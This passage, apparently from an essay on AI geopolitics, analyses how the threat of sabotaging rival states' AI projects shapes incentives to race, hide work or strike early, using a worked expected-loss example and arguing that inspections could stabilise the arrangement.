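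The threat of sabotage weakens the dangerous incentive to race openly, because a state gains little by doing so if rivals will almost certainly wreck its project. But the threat also gives the leading state a reason to hide its work and the trailing state a reason to strike early. Pimpale notes that sabotage works only before the lead becomes too large.

Suppose a lagging state believes there is a 40% chance that its rival's new data centre will allow the rival to dominate it, a loss of 100. Sabotage now would work 90% of the time and lead to retaliation, a loss of 30. It would prevent an expected loss of 0.4 × 0.9 × 100, or 36, which is more than the loss from retaliation. In a year, the state will know for certain what the data centre is for, but sabotage will work only 20% of the time. It would then prevent an expected loss of at most 20, which is less than the loss from retaliation. The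 state therefore has a reason to attack now, even though there is a 60% chance that the project is harmless.

Germany's generals felt this pressure in 1914. Stable nuclear deterrence is different because a state with secure missiles can still retaliate after an attack, while a state that relies on sabotage loses its ability to respond if it waits.

Inspections could remove much of this pressure. If they convinced the lagging state that the chance of danger was only 10%, sabotage would prevent an expected loss of 9, and the state would leave the data centre alone. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections, and Delaney thinks the arrangement's stability depends on them. Without inspections, states would probably race to strike first instead of racing to build AI. Inspections would also allow states to enforce an ordinary agreement,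 with sabotage as one way to punish a state that broke it.
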